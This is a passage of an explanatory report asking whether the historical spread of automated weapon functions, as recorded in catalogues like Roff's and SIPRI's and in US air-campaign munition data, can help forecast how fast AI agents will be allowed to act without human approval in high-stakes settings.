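# Can the spread of automated weapon functions predict how fast AI agents gain autonomy?

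## What is being forecast, and how would a base rate help?

Since the 1940s, armed forces have handed machines particular tasks, such as steering a weapon towards its target, following a route or recognising a vehicle in a sensor image. These functions spread at different rates, which catalogues of weapon systems partly record. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now face a related decision about AI agents, which are systems built on a general-purpose AI model that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. The question is whether the pace of military automation helps predict how soon people will let agents act without approval where mistakes have serious consequences. No published study appears to have worked through that inference in full.

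Phalanx is a gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. It automatically searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and stops firing, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an undated page on a US Defense Department website. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the Navy wanted responses faster than human reactions allow. An AI agent may also be able to complete an act by itself, such as matching an invoice to an order and releasing the payment, or reading a patient's test results and changing a prescription. The forecast concerns whether anyone allows it to do so, which is a separate question from whether it can.

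Payments and prescriptions are both high-stakes settings, meaning uses in which an error can cause death, serious injury, large financial loss or irreversible damage. Because the definition depends on the use, an agent that switches from drafting appointment reminders to changing doses moves from a low-stakes setting to a high-stakes one, even if its code stays the same.

### Autonomy, one function at a time

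People use the word "autonomy" for several different things. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines a machine as autonomous in a task if it can carry out the task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. It then describes three ways experts judge how autonomous a machine is. Some look at how much humans take part in the task. Engineers often look at how well the machine copes with uncertainty, and sort machines into automatic, automated and autonomous, though they disagree about where the boundaries lie. Boulanin prefers the third way, which is to look at which functions the machine performs by itself.

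He considers each function separately because a single weapon may navigate and report its own faults without help but still wait for a person before it fires, and one score for the whole system would hide that difference. He groups the functions into mobility, health management (such as managing power or detecting faults), interoperability with other machines and with people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons worry mainly about the last two. The same approach suits AI agents. A company may let an agent read every email and search every database without asking, but require a signature before it sends money. Calling that agent "autonomous" or "not autonomous" would lose information needed for a forecast.

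Some experts reject the vocabulary altogether. Boulanin cites a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money because humans supervise every system to some degree. This is a fair objection to grading whole systems, but it has less force against counting functions, since one can observe whether a person approved a given shot or payment.

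The most influential official definition is based on a function. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2012 version used "human operator", but the new one still defines an operator as a person, so little changes. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes many homing missiles that guide themselves after launch, as long as the tactics for using them make it likely that the seeker will meet only the chosen target. A missile's category can therefore depend on how its crew uses it.

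The definition has known weak points. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that Heather Roff, who compiled an early database of weapon functions, asked whether "select" means anything more than "detect". The 2023 text partly answers her question by describing target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object that readers still apply the definition to the drone or missile, when the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets may be making the choice. They would extend it to any agent, embodied or not, that can select and engage targets without an operator. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.

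Within any one function, human control comes in degrees. Three are enough for most purposes:

- **Approval of each action.** The machine prepares the act and a person must consent before it happens. Military writers call this a human "in the loop". An agent at this level fills in the payment form and waits.
- **Supervision with a veto.** The machine acts unless a person stops it, with the human "on the loop". The agent schedules the payment for five o'clock, and a clerk can cancel it until then.
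- **No supervision.** The machine acts and nobody is in a position to intervene, with the human "out of the loop". The agent pays, and the clerk finds the entry in the monthly accounts.

Boulanin notes that a machine may also move back and forth between these degrees, depending on the difficulty of the mission, the surroundings and, most of all, legal and policy limits. The degree of control on paper is an upper limit on the control people exercise, because they may not have time to use a veto. The Defense Department expects the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon to be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but a gun that outpaces human reactions is built for situations that may leave very little time to do so. An accounts clerk with 4,000 scheduled payments on a screen may likewise have too little time to check each one.

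US policy does not require the strictest degree of human control. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has no "human in the loop" requirement and never uses the phrase, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision. The department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and the approval process depends on how the weapon will be used. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden attacks, and that fire only at materiel targets such as incoming missiles, are exempt from that review and go through ordinary procurement.

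A machine may therefore be able to act on its own long before people let it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of security law, Noah Tan describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. Anduril says the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and it has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity. The delay in permission is the time between a machine being able to do a task and people letting it do so without approving each action. Because the abilities of AI agents are growing very quickly, this delay may be the larger part of what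 a forecaster has to estimate.

### Forecasting from past cases

One way to estimate that delay is to study agents themselves, including their error rates, the rules that govern them, and the plans of the companies that sell them. Another is to look at how long comparable permissions took in the past. The frequency or speed found in those past cases is called a base rate, and the set of cases is called a reference class.

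The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979) that people rely too much on the details of the case in front of them and neglect what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later named these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Their best-known example is a team Kahneman belonged to, which expected to finish writing a school curriculum in roughly 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After the team made its forecast, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

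The 1979 paper also contains a rule for combining the two views. Let m be the average for the reference class, e the forecaster's estimate from the details of the case, and c a number between 0 and 1 for how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. The corrected forecast is then

m + c(e − m).

When c = 0, the details of the case have no predictive value and the forecast equals the class average, m. The forecaster may ignore the class only when c = 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that past permissions took 20 years on average, that an analyst of AI agents expects 4, and that c is 0.5. The corrected forecast is then 12 years. The difficulty lies in estimating m and c.

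Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for budgets. A forecaster identifies a class of similar finished projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution. He and two colleagues had compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects and found average overruns of about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Guidance he helped write for the British Department for Transport in 2004 used such distributions to recommend how much planners should add to their estimates. For railways, it recommended adding 40% for an even chance of an overrun, or 57% to cut that chance to one in five. When reviewers applied the 57% increase to a proposed Edinburgh tram line, the estimate rose from £255 million to about £400 million.

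Two features of the method carry over to weapons and agents. First, it produces a distribution, which shows how widely past cases varied as well as where their middle lies. Second, the class must include failures. If Kahneman's team had looked only at curricula that reached the classroom, they would have expected to take seven to ten years and missed the 40% that failed. Likewise, a list of weapon functions must include the ones that armed forces tried and abandoned. However, only a handful of weapon functions have a usable history, while Flyvbjerg had hundreds of projects with costs measured in the same way.

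A deeper difficulty is that the same case belongs to several classes, and their base rates can conflict. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the standard illustration, in which nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. A doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis then has two correct rates that support opposite advice. Similarly, an agent that changes prescriptions is an autonomous function that can kill, a piece of business software, a tool that a regulated profession uses, and a product of general-purpose AI. Autonomy has spread at a different speed in each of these classes.

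Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. "AI agents in high-stakes settings" is a narrow class, but its history is only a few years long. "New technologies" offers plenty of data but bears very little resemblance to AI agents. Autonomous weapon functions fall somewhere between. As with the agents, errors have grave consequences and an authority can withhold permission, but weapon functions have few buyers, much secrecy and hardware that stays in service for decades. No formula determines how much those differences count. A forecaster can choose the classes before looking at their rates, and report how much the answer changes from one class to another.

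### The curve behind the word "fast"

To compare speeds one needs a common measure. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users hold out, which gives an S-shaped adoption curve. The usual formula for it is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of possible users or systems that have the technology at time t. K is the share at which adoption levels off. The date t0 is the midpoint, when adoption has reached half of K and is growing fastest. The rate r sets how steeply adoption rises. While adoption is still far below K, it grows by a factor of about exp(r) each year.

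The rate is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the years adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Set A(t) equal to pK, where p is a fraction of the ceiling, and solve for the time:

t = t0 + (1/r) ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is ln 9 at p = 0.9 and −ln 9 at p = 0.1, so the two dates are 2 ln 9 / r apart, which equals ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r. A rate of 0.2 a year gives a 10-to-90 time of 22 years, and a rate of 1 gives a little over four. The percentages are shares of the ceiling, so if adoption levels off at 30% of systems, the 10-to-90 time is how long adoption takes to rise from 3% to 27%.

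In 1957, Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States and treated the starting date, the rate and the ceiling as needing separate explanations. In 1961, Edwin Mansfield found that more profitable industrial innovations spread faster among firms, while those requiring a larger investment spread more slowly. Neither result supports treating the rate r as constant across technologies.

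The formula also shows that history might be most useful for estimating the ceiling, K. Early in the climb, A(t) is close to K exp(r(t − t0)), and data from that stage cannot separate K from the midpoint, t0. A technology heading for 20% and one heading for 100% look the same at first if the second reaches its midpoint (ln 5)/r ≈ 1.61/r years later. Early figures on agents can therefore suggest a rate, but they contain almost no information about where use will level off, which has to come from older technologies whose curves have flattened.

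A logistic curve can only rise, which limits its use for modelling permission, because an authority can withdraw permission after an accident. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) lists the logistic among the classical diffusion models but proposes a different curve for AI agents, in which early use driven by novelty decays while use driven by usefulness grows. That curve can dip before it recovers. A logistic forecast assumes that any such reversal will be small.

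### Four things that "adoption" can mean

The formula works for any share, so what it forecasts depends on what the share measures. Writers on military technology use "adoption" for at least four quantities, and each has a counterpart for AI agents.

| Meaning | For a weapon function | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| First fielding | The year the first system with the function enters service | The year the first organisation lets an agent do the task in live operation |
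| Share of systems | The fraction of weapon systems that have the function | The fraction of agent products that can do the task unaided |
| Share of states | The fraction of states that own such a system | The fraction of organisations that use such an agent |
| Share of uses | The fraction of engagements in which the machine fires without approval of the shot | The fraction of payments or prescriptions that the agent completes without approval |

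First fielding is a single date rather than a curve. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as fielded once forces have it available for operational use, as opposed to testing or exercises. Even so, the date depends heavily on how the function is defined, and the first autonomous weapon either entered service more than forty years ago or has not yet done so. Phalanx, a supervised gun that finds and fires at its own targets, meets the department's definition of an autonomous weapon. It went into production in 1978 after sea trials the year before. Tan, in Just Security, traces the capacity for full autonomy to the early 1990s and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out and attacks radar emitters. Bondar and Mande write for CSIS that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, by which they mean a machine that takes a goal, plans its route, finds its target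 and decides how to strike.

The share of systems with a given function is the easiest measure to get from a catalogue, because its compilers can record whether each weapon has that function. It measures what weapons can do, and it tends to count types, so a missile bought by the thousand counts as much as one bought by the dozen. The share of states with the function measures how widely the technology has spread. It ignores how often anyone turns the function on, and it counts a navy that owns one ship with an automatic gun the same as a navy that owns eighty.

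Only the share of uses measures permission. It equals the fraction of all uses that involve a capable machine, multiplied by the fraction of those in which people let the machine act without approval. In another invented example, agents able to release payments handle 80% of a firm's invoices, and the firm requires a signature on 90% of those. The share of payments made without approval is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. A survey recording only whether the firm "uses agents for payments" would show full adoption. The Altius drone is a military example of the same gap, since it has the ability to act without approval but, by the chief executive's account, the second fraction is zero.

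The share of uses is therefore the closest match to the question about agents, but for weapons it is also the hardest to observe. Armed forces seldom publish how often they leave an automatic mode switched on, and outsiders can disagree even about a single episode. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator performs its strikes. Use of software agents is easier to track, because a company can log every approval it gives or waives. A forecast from weapons to agents therefore has to take a rate measured mostly in systems and states and apply it to a share of uses. This assumes that permission spreads about as fast as ability, which the delay in permission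 gives us reason to doubt.

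## What do the catalogues of autonomous weapon systems record?

A catalogue of weapons should be most useful for measuring the share of systems that have a given function. Researchers have published three substantial catalogues that list individual weapons and note what each can do by itself. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, released one in 2016, and SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, released another in 2017. Two academics added a smaller one in 2023 on loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for a target before they attack. Roff and SIPRI wrote for diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, who wanted to know what already existed. Neither set out to measure how fast anything spread, so a forecaster has to check what each list counts before fitting a trend to it.

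### Roff's database of 284 weapons

In the first three years of the UN talks, delegates usually mentioned only two or three deployed weapons that looked autonomous, such as the Israeli Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better information, and Roff took up the request. Conn reports that Roff started from the five countries that export the most arms (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany) and identified the main manufacturers in each. She then used public sources to code 284 systems that those firms made and those countries had deployed.

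*Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes 2017), a set of slides about the project, shows a percentage beside each country: 31% for the United States, 27% for Russia and 5% for each of the others. These add up to 73%, so they are probably shares of world arms exports and not of the database. If so, the countries that make about a quarter of exported weapons are missing. Israel is left out, although its Harpy was the delegates' standard example.

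Roff coded about 20 variables for each weapon. The slides list 15 key ones, of which 14 are simple yes-or-no codes and one, fire control, runs from 0 to 4. She then combined most of them into three indices:

| Index | Main functions it combines |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, persistence, navigation, homing |
| Self-direction | Identifying targets, telling target images apart, ranking targets, acquiring them |
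| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals and planning, changing its own goals, learning |

Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1.0. The scores help to compare weapons, but like a single grade for a whole weapon, they don't show which functions it has. If the four self-mobility items had equal weights, a weapon that could move and home would score 0.5, the same as one that could move and navigate. The yes-or-no codes are more useful than the indices for measuring the spread of a single function.

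According to Conn, most "smart" weapons score high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any have self-determination. Roff saw the emerging trend in communications and target identification, including systems that tell friend from foe. She also saw it in weapons that can learn or change their plans after launch. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reports from her study that homing was the first targeting technology and is now widespread. These accounts give a rough ranking of the functions, but no percentage for any of them.

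It is unclear whether the database records when each function first appeared. None of its 15 key variables is a date, but a summary of Roff and Moyes's briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, describes the file as a spreadsheet of systems, their developers and "other metrics", which could include years. Calling a function "emerging" requires some knowledge of dates, but Roff may have relied on her general knowledge of the field rather than the database.

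Secondary accounts are a poor substitute for a column of starting dates. Popular Science quotes another outlet's statement that homing missiles date from the 1960s. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) puts heat-seeking missiles in the 1950s, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes a homing torpedo that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. An error of two decades in the starting date would badly distort any estimate of how fast a function spread.

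There is also some doubt about whether the database covers only deployed systems. Roff described it that way, but *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), by Article 36, the British campaign group that was her partner in the project, says that it also includes emerging systems. A weapon still in development shows what engineers are attempting, but counting it as adopted would make its functions look more common than they were.

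### SIPRI's sample of 381 systems

SIPRI's dataset is larger, and its compilers published more of its details. Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen described it in November 2017, in the full study that followed his primer. By April of that year it held 381 military systems, each with at least one autonomous function. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. Aircraft were the largest group, at 221, followed by 90 ground systems and 68 at sea.

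The two researchers worked from industry guides, company websites, newspaper articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what they found. They concentrated on 12 large arms-producing countries and did not aim for a complete list. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, was not among the 12.

The table below gives the counts by capability area. A system can appear in more than one row, and the last column is calculated from SIPRI's counts.

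| Capability area | Systems | Share of all 381 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | 73% |
| Targeting | 154 | 40% |
| Intelligence | 56 | 15% |
| Interoperability | 55 | 14% |
| Health management | 42 | 11% |

Of the 336 systems in the dataset that can move, 277 (82%) direct their own movement. This percentage does not apply to military vehicles and aircraft in general, because SIPRI included only systems with some autonomy.

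The mobility figure also depends on a broad definition of autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that most systems with "autonomous navigation" follow a series of points that a person has entered, which they say is arguably not true autonomy. The interoperability figure includes systems that could work as part of a swarm, but all of these were still in development or demonstration, and no armed force was using them.

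The targeting figure is the most relevant to high-stakes decisions, and it divides into four groups:

- 50 systems find or track targets but leave the decision to fire to a person.
- 49 can engage a target without a person's direct involvement.
- 31 help a person to find targets, but public sources do not settle whether they can also fire by themselves.
- 24 carry no weapon, or have unclear armed status, and pass on what they detect.

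Missing information alone therefore leaves a range of 28% to 46% for the share of the 175 armed systems that can engage automatically. The lower figure applies if none of the 31 uncertain systems can fire by itself, and the higher figure applies if all of them can.

The 49 systems in SIPRI's appendix are 19 air defence systems, 17 active protection systems (which shield armoured vehicles by intercepting incoming missiles), three robotic sentry guns, nine loitering weapons and one unmanned aircraft under development. No armed force uses 14 of them. Only seven of the active protection systems were in use in 2017, and another six were fully developed but no army had formally acquired them. The number of systems that can engage targets automatically is therefore noticeably higher than the number fielded.

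SIPRI left guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes out of its dataset because mapping them would have required a separate study. The appendix lists 18 of them, starting with the V-2 rocket of 1944, but SIPRI says the sample is not representative. Homing is mainly a missile function, so the dataset misses most of the weapons that have it. Roff's database does include missiles, such as the Brimstone. A forecaster who wants to compare how fast homing and automatic engagement spread would have to use a different list for each, and any difference in speed could come from how the compilers chose their samples.

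Other writers have nevertheless treated the sample as a complete count. In a briefing on killer robots, UNA-UK (2018), a British charity that supports the United Nations, wrote that SIPRI had identified "at least 381 autonomous systems". Those are the systems that two researchers could verify in a year, and most are remotely operated machines with a few autonomous functions added.

### Loitering munitions and later lists

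The third catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), covers a narrower class in more depth. It describes the technical features, development history and use of 24 loitering munitions from around the world. The choice of class is sensible, because SIPRI had found that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by themselves.

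Watts and Bode drew on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, social media posts and earlier catalogues. Reusing earlier catalogues can carry an error from one list into the next, so agreement between the two may not be independent confirmation. Where they found nothing about a feature, they wrote "No Data Available", which is clearer than a blank that a reader could mistake for "absent". They also warn that different actors have used "autonomy" to mean different things, so public accounts of the same weapon can be vague or contradictory.

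In April 2026 the catalogue was still in its first version. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) describes ten systems as examples "that can inform thinking", not as a sample. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a successor on the scale of Roff's database or SIPRI's. The gap extends beyond weapons. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports on a Stanford workshop that listed measuring threats from deployed AI, including autonomous weapons, among six central problems for researchers.

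### Can a catalogue yield an adoption curve?

None of these catalogues supplies all three things an adoption curve needs for every year it covers: the number of systems in service that have the function, the total number in service that could have it, and a rule for deciding what counts as having it.

**No denominator.** SIPRI's 381 systems all have some autonomy, so the dataset cannot show what fraction of weapons lack it. Roff set out to code all the deployed systems of the manufacturers she chose, including those without a given function, and her database could therefore give a share for 2016. That would be one point on the curve. Without a denominator for each year, a rising count may hide a falling share, as in this invented example of an armed force that buys many new types of cheap drone:

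| Year | Types with the function | All types in service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 2010 | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| 2020 | 90 | 300 | 30% |

A catalogue that lists only the types with the function would show 50% growth each decade. A forecaster would conclude that the function was spreading at a rate r of about 0.04 a year, when the share of the force that had it was falling.

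The choice of denominator is also a judgement. Weapons that home on a target make up a much larger share of guided missiles than of all munitions, and either denominator is legitimate. Counting states mostly avoids this problem because the number of states is known. SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 46% of the UN's 193 members.

SIPRI's appendix gives one year and one number of users for most of the 49 systems that can engage automatically. These figures allow a rough count of new types over time, but they don't show how each type spread from state to state. The entry for Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun, gives 1980 and 22 users. That could mean a new buyer roughly every 20 months, or a rush in the 1980s and almost no new buyers afterwards. A starting date and one later total are not enough to estimate the ceiling, rate and midpoint of a logistic curve.

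The recorded years also refer to different events. Phalanx is listed under 1980, two years after its production began. Taranis, a British unmanned aircraft still in development, is listed under 2030. For the cancelled loitering weapons, the year appears to be when the project ended. Seven of the 49 systems have no year, and 32 have both a year and at least one user.

**Retired and cancelled systems.** Roff coded weapons in service at the time and left out those already retired, which makes growth look faster than it was. Suppose 16 new types with a given function enter service in every decade from the 1980s to the 2010s, and half of each group leaves service in every later decade. A list of the types in service in 2020 would contain 2 from the 1980s, 4 from the 1990s, 8 from the 2000s and 16 from the 2010s. Introductions would appear to double every decade, even though their rate was constant.

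SIPRI's dataset includes some retired systems and 11 cancelled ones. Five of the cancelled systems are among the nine loitering weapons that could engage targets by themselves. That is more than half of the group, compared with 3% of the whole dataset. Loitering weapons may be cancelled unusually often, or the researchers may have looked harder for cancellations in a class that interested them. A project that a ministry ended quietly may never have appeared in a brochure or press report, so the true cancellation rate for the other classes could be much higher than 3%.

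Boulanin and Verbruggen doubt that their count of 42 systems with health management is representative, because newspapers and sales brochures seldom mention such functions. A low count may mean that a function is rare or that it does not help to sell a weapon. Counts can also be too high, since a company may call a quite modest function "autonomous". The 31 uncertain systems suggest that secrecy affects the more sensitive functions most. China's sales figures are so incomplete that SIPRI had to estimate the rank of Chinese arms makers.

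The catalogues count each type of weapon once, however widely it is used. Skyguard, an air defence gun with 35 user states in SIPRI's appendix, therefore adds as much to the total as China's LD2000, which has one. The distortion can be even larger for the number of weapons built. If an arsenal held ten missiles of each of nine types that have a function, and 10,000 of a tenth type that lacks it, 90% of the types would have the function but fewer than 1% of the missiles would. None of the three catalogues solves this problem, and armed forces often keep the size of their stocks secret.

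Joining several catalogues into one series would show growth that never happened, because they use different rules for what counts. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision. Comparing that with SIPRI's count of 89 countries two years later would suggest that automatic air defence had almost tripled, but the 89 include countries whose systems SIPRI calls semi-automatic. The rise from nine loitering weapons in SIPRI's list to 24 in Watts and Bode's 2023 catalogue isn't evidence of growth either, because only SIPRI required that the weapons be able to attack by themselves.

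Changes in official definitions may make this worse. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive and also requires a review every year, as CSIS notes. If researchers code weapons by the current US definition, their totals could jump whenever the wording changes. Software updates can also make an entry outdated, because it describes a weapon at one date. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small AI models that Ukrainian firms can quickly retrain and update as the battlefield changes. A drone type could therefore gain target recognition without becoming a new type.

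These faults bias an estimate of speed in different directions. Leaving out retired systems makes adoption look faster, and so does joining lists with increasingly loose definitions. Leaving out guided munitions hides much of the early spread of homing, and secrecy can keep a function out of the catalogues until years after armed forces began to use it. Adjusting the totals by a fixed percentage would therefore not correct these faults.

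Catalogues are better at setting limits on how fast a weapon function spread than at tracing its full course. A dated entry with a user shows that at least one state had a system by then, unless the entry is wrong, and a count of user states is normally a minimum. A forecaster can therefore reject some speeds as too slow. Rejecting speeds as too fast requires evidence that states not listed as having a function really lacked it, which the catalogues seldom provide.

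Even a complete list of what the systems can do would not show how often people let them act. Watts and Bode say they cannot know whether armed forces have fielded the autonomous features that a munition may contain, partly because the rules of engagement are uncertain. Boulanin and Verbruggen had the same problem with air defence systems, which have been in service for decades. They could list the systems' engagement modes, but found too little information on the rules governing them for a detailed comparison.

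## How fast did homing and automated navigation spread?

Air forces count the munitions they drop, which provides a better record of homing and navigation than any catalogue of weapon types. For several American-led air campaigns since 1991, public sources give the fraction of bombs and missiles used that could correct their own course. Before 1991, the record consists mainly of the dates when weapons first appeared and scattered evidence of which other states had them.

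Homing is a weapon's ability to steer itself towards an identified target. Automated navigation is a machine's ability to work out its position and follow a route. American statistics group weapons with either function together as precision-guided munitions. The Pentagon defines a precision-guided munition as a "guided weapon intended to destroy a point target and minimize collateral damage" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This definition is based on a weapon's purpose, so it also covers bombs that a person steers all the way down.

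### Homing from 1943 to 1991

The most detailed history is Barry Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Watts traces homing to March 1943, when the German Navy introduced a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship. Only three submarines used it before an improved model replaced it. An American sound-homing torpedo sank a German submarine that May, so two states had homing torpedoes within about two months.

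The best-known guided weapon of 1943, a German glide bomb, relied on a crew member to steer it by radio instead of homing on its target. German bombers used it to sink the Italian battleship *Roma* that September. By 1945 the US Navy had a glide bomb that found ships with its own radar. Watts judges that none of these weapons had a major influence on the war, although by the war's end the American torpedo was credited with sinking 37 submarines.

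The table uses Watts's dates for torpedoes, laser-guided bombs and satellite-guided bombs, and generally accepted dates for the other steps. Every figure in the last column is a minimum.

| Step | First service or combat use | Other states known to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound-homing torpedo | Germany, 1943 | United States, 1943 |
| Inertial guidance (V-2 rocket) | Germany, 1944 | United States and Soviet Union, 1950s |
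| Heat-seeking air-to-air missile | United States, 1956 | Taiwan, 1958; Soviet Union, early 1960s |
| Laser-guided bomb | United States, 1968 | Britain and Saudi Arabia by 1991 |
| Terrain matching in cruise missiles | United States, early 1980s | Soviet Union, mid-1980s |
| Low-cost satellite-guided bomb | United States, 1999 | None during the 1999 campaign |

During the Cold War, countries often acquired weapons as gifts or purchases from a superpower. The Soviet SA-2, an air defence missile that a radar crew steers from the ground, shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. By the end of 1962 it had shot down other U-2s over China and Cuba, and in 1965 it appeared in North Vietnam. Within five years it was present in at least four countries, though not necessarily operated by their own troops. In 1967 Egypt sank an Israeli destroyer with Soviet-supplied Styx anti-ship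 missiles.

A full count of owners by year would be much better evidence than these sightings, but Boulanin and Verbruggen's small sample of guided munitions cannot provide one. *To compete or strategically retreat* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2025) uses a dataset that tracks which countries acquired guided munitions, cruise missiles and six other capabilities from 1980 to 2017. The dataset begins 37 years after the first homing torpedo, so it does not cover the early growth in ownership.

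Early homing missiles also worked badly, so the dates they entered service are a poor guide to actual use. American crews fired more than 600 Sparrow radar-guided missiles in Southeast Asia, and fewer than one in ten destroyed its target. By 1972 US Navy crews preferred the simpler heat-seeking Sidewinder. The Sparrow became reliable only with solid-state electronics, which entered production versions in 1976. A forecaster who dated radar homing from the first Sparrow in service would include almost two decades in which it seldom worked in combat.

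Laser-guided bombs, by contrast, worked almost at once, but the US Air Force took 19 years to build its operations around them. In the first combat trial, from May to August 1968, more than half of 76 bombs hit their targets directly. In 1969, 61% of about 1,600 did. The Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam had survived some 870 sorties between 1965 and 1968, in which 11 aircraft were lost. On 13 May 1972, 14 aircraft dropped 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 smaller unguided ones on it, knocking one of its spans off its support.

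Even so, Watts estimates that laser-guided bombs made up no more than a third of 1% of the more than 8 million tons that US aircraft dropped in Southeast Asia. After the war the Air Force improved the bombs but did not commit to them, because many of its leaders believed that a modern aircraft with a good bombing computer could do nearly as well with cheaper, unguided bombs. Watts also blames the culture of fighter squadrons, where a pilot's standing depended on skill at dive bombing. The Air Force made guided weapons central to its plans for attacking ground targets only after the Gulf War of 1991, and Watts finds that US Navy aviators were half-hearted about them for another decade.

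Other parts of the US armed forces adopted homing at very different speeds. American submariners turned to homing torpedoes before the Second World War ended, and the only unguided torpedo the US Navy fielded afterwards carried a nuclear warhead. American tank crews were still firing unguided rounds from their main guns when Watts wrote in 2007. Homing therefore has no single adoption rate even within one country, and the air campaign figures describe only one group of users.

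### Navigation: a long wait and a quick finish

Inertial guidance estimates a machine's position from its own measured motion, without outside signals. Ballistic missiles used it from the 1940s, but it took far longer to reach ordinary bombs. The US Air Force and Navy both successfully tested inexpensive inertial kits for bombs in the late 1980s, then ignored them until after the Gulf War.

Terrain matching, which compares the ground below with a stored map, let cruise missiles correct the errors that build up over a long flight. By 1991 the US Navy's Tomahawk could strike a fixed target from 1,000 nautical miles away with accuracy close to that of a laser-guided bomb dropped nearby. But the Tomahawks bought up to 2001 cost an average of $1.98 million each, about 60 times as much as a satellite-guided bomb. At that price the missile could never make up a large share of the munitions in a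 long campaign.

US work on military satellite navigation began in the 1960s. In 1973 the Pentagon told the Air Force to merge the competing projects into what became the Global Positioning System (GPS), and the first satellite of the main series went into orbit in 1978. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a low-cost bomb that used GPS, saw combat 21 years later, in 1999, over Serbia. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*, only the B-2 bomber could carry it that year, but by 2001 practically every US combat aircraft could. Once the satellites and aircraft existed, the bomb spread across the fleet in about two years.

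Uncrewed aircraft had reached a similar stage by then. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two types that American forces used extensively over Afghanistan and Iraq. An onboard computer flew the Global Hawk along a pre-programmed route from take-off to landing, while operators on the ground piloted the Predator remotely. The two aircraft did similar surveillance with very different degrees of automated navigation, but a count of "drones" would have grouped them together.

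#### Why land vehicles lagged

In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best entrant covered 7.4 miles of a 150-mile course. By then, cruise missiles had been flying hundreds of miles by themselves in combat for 13 years.

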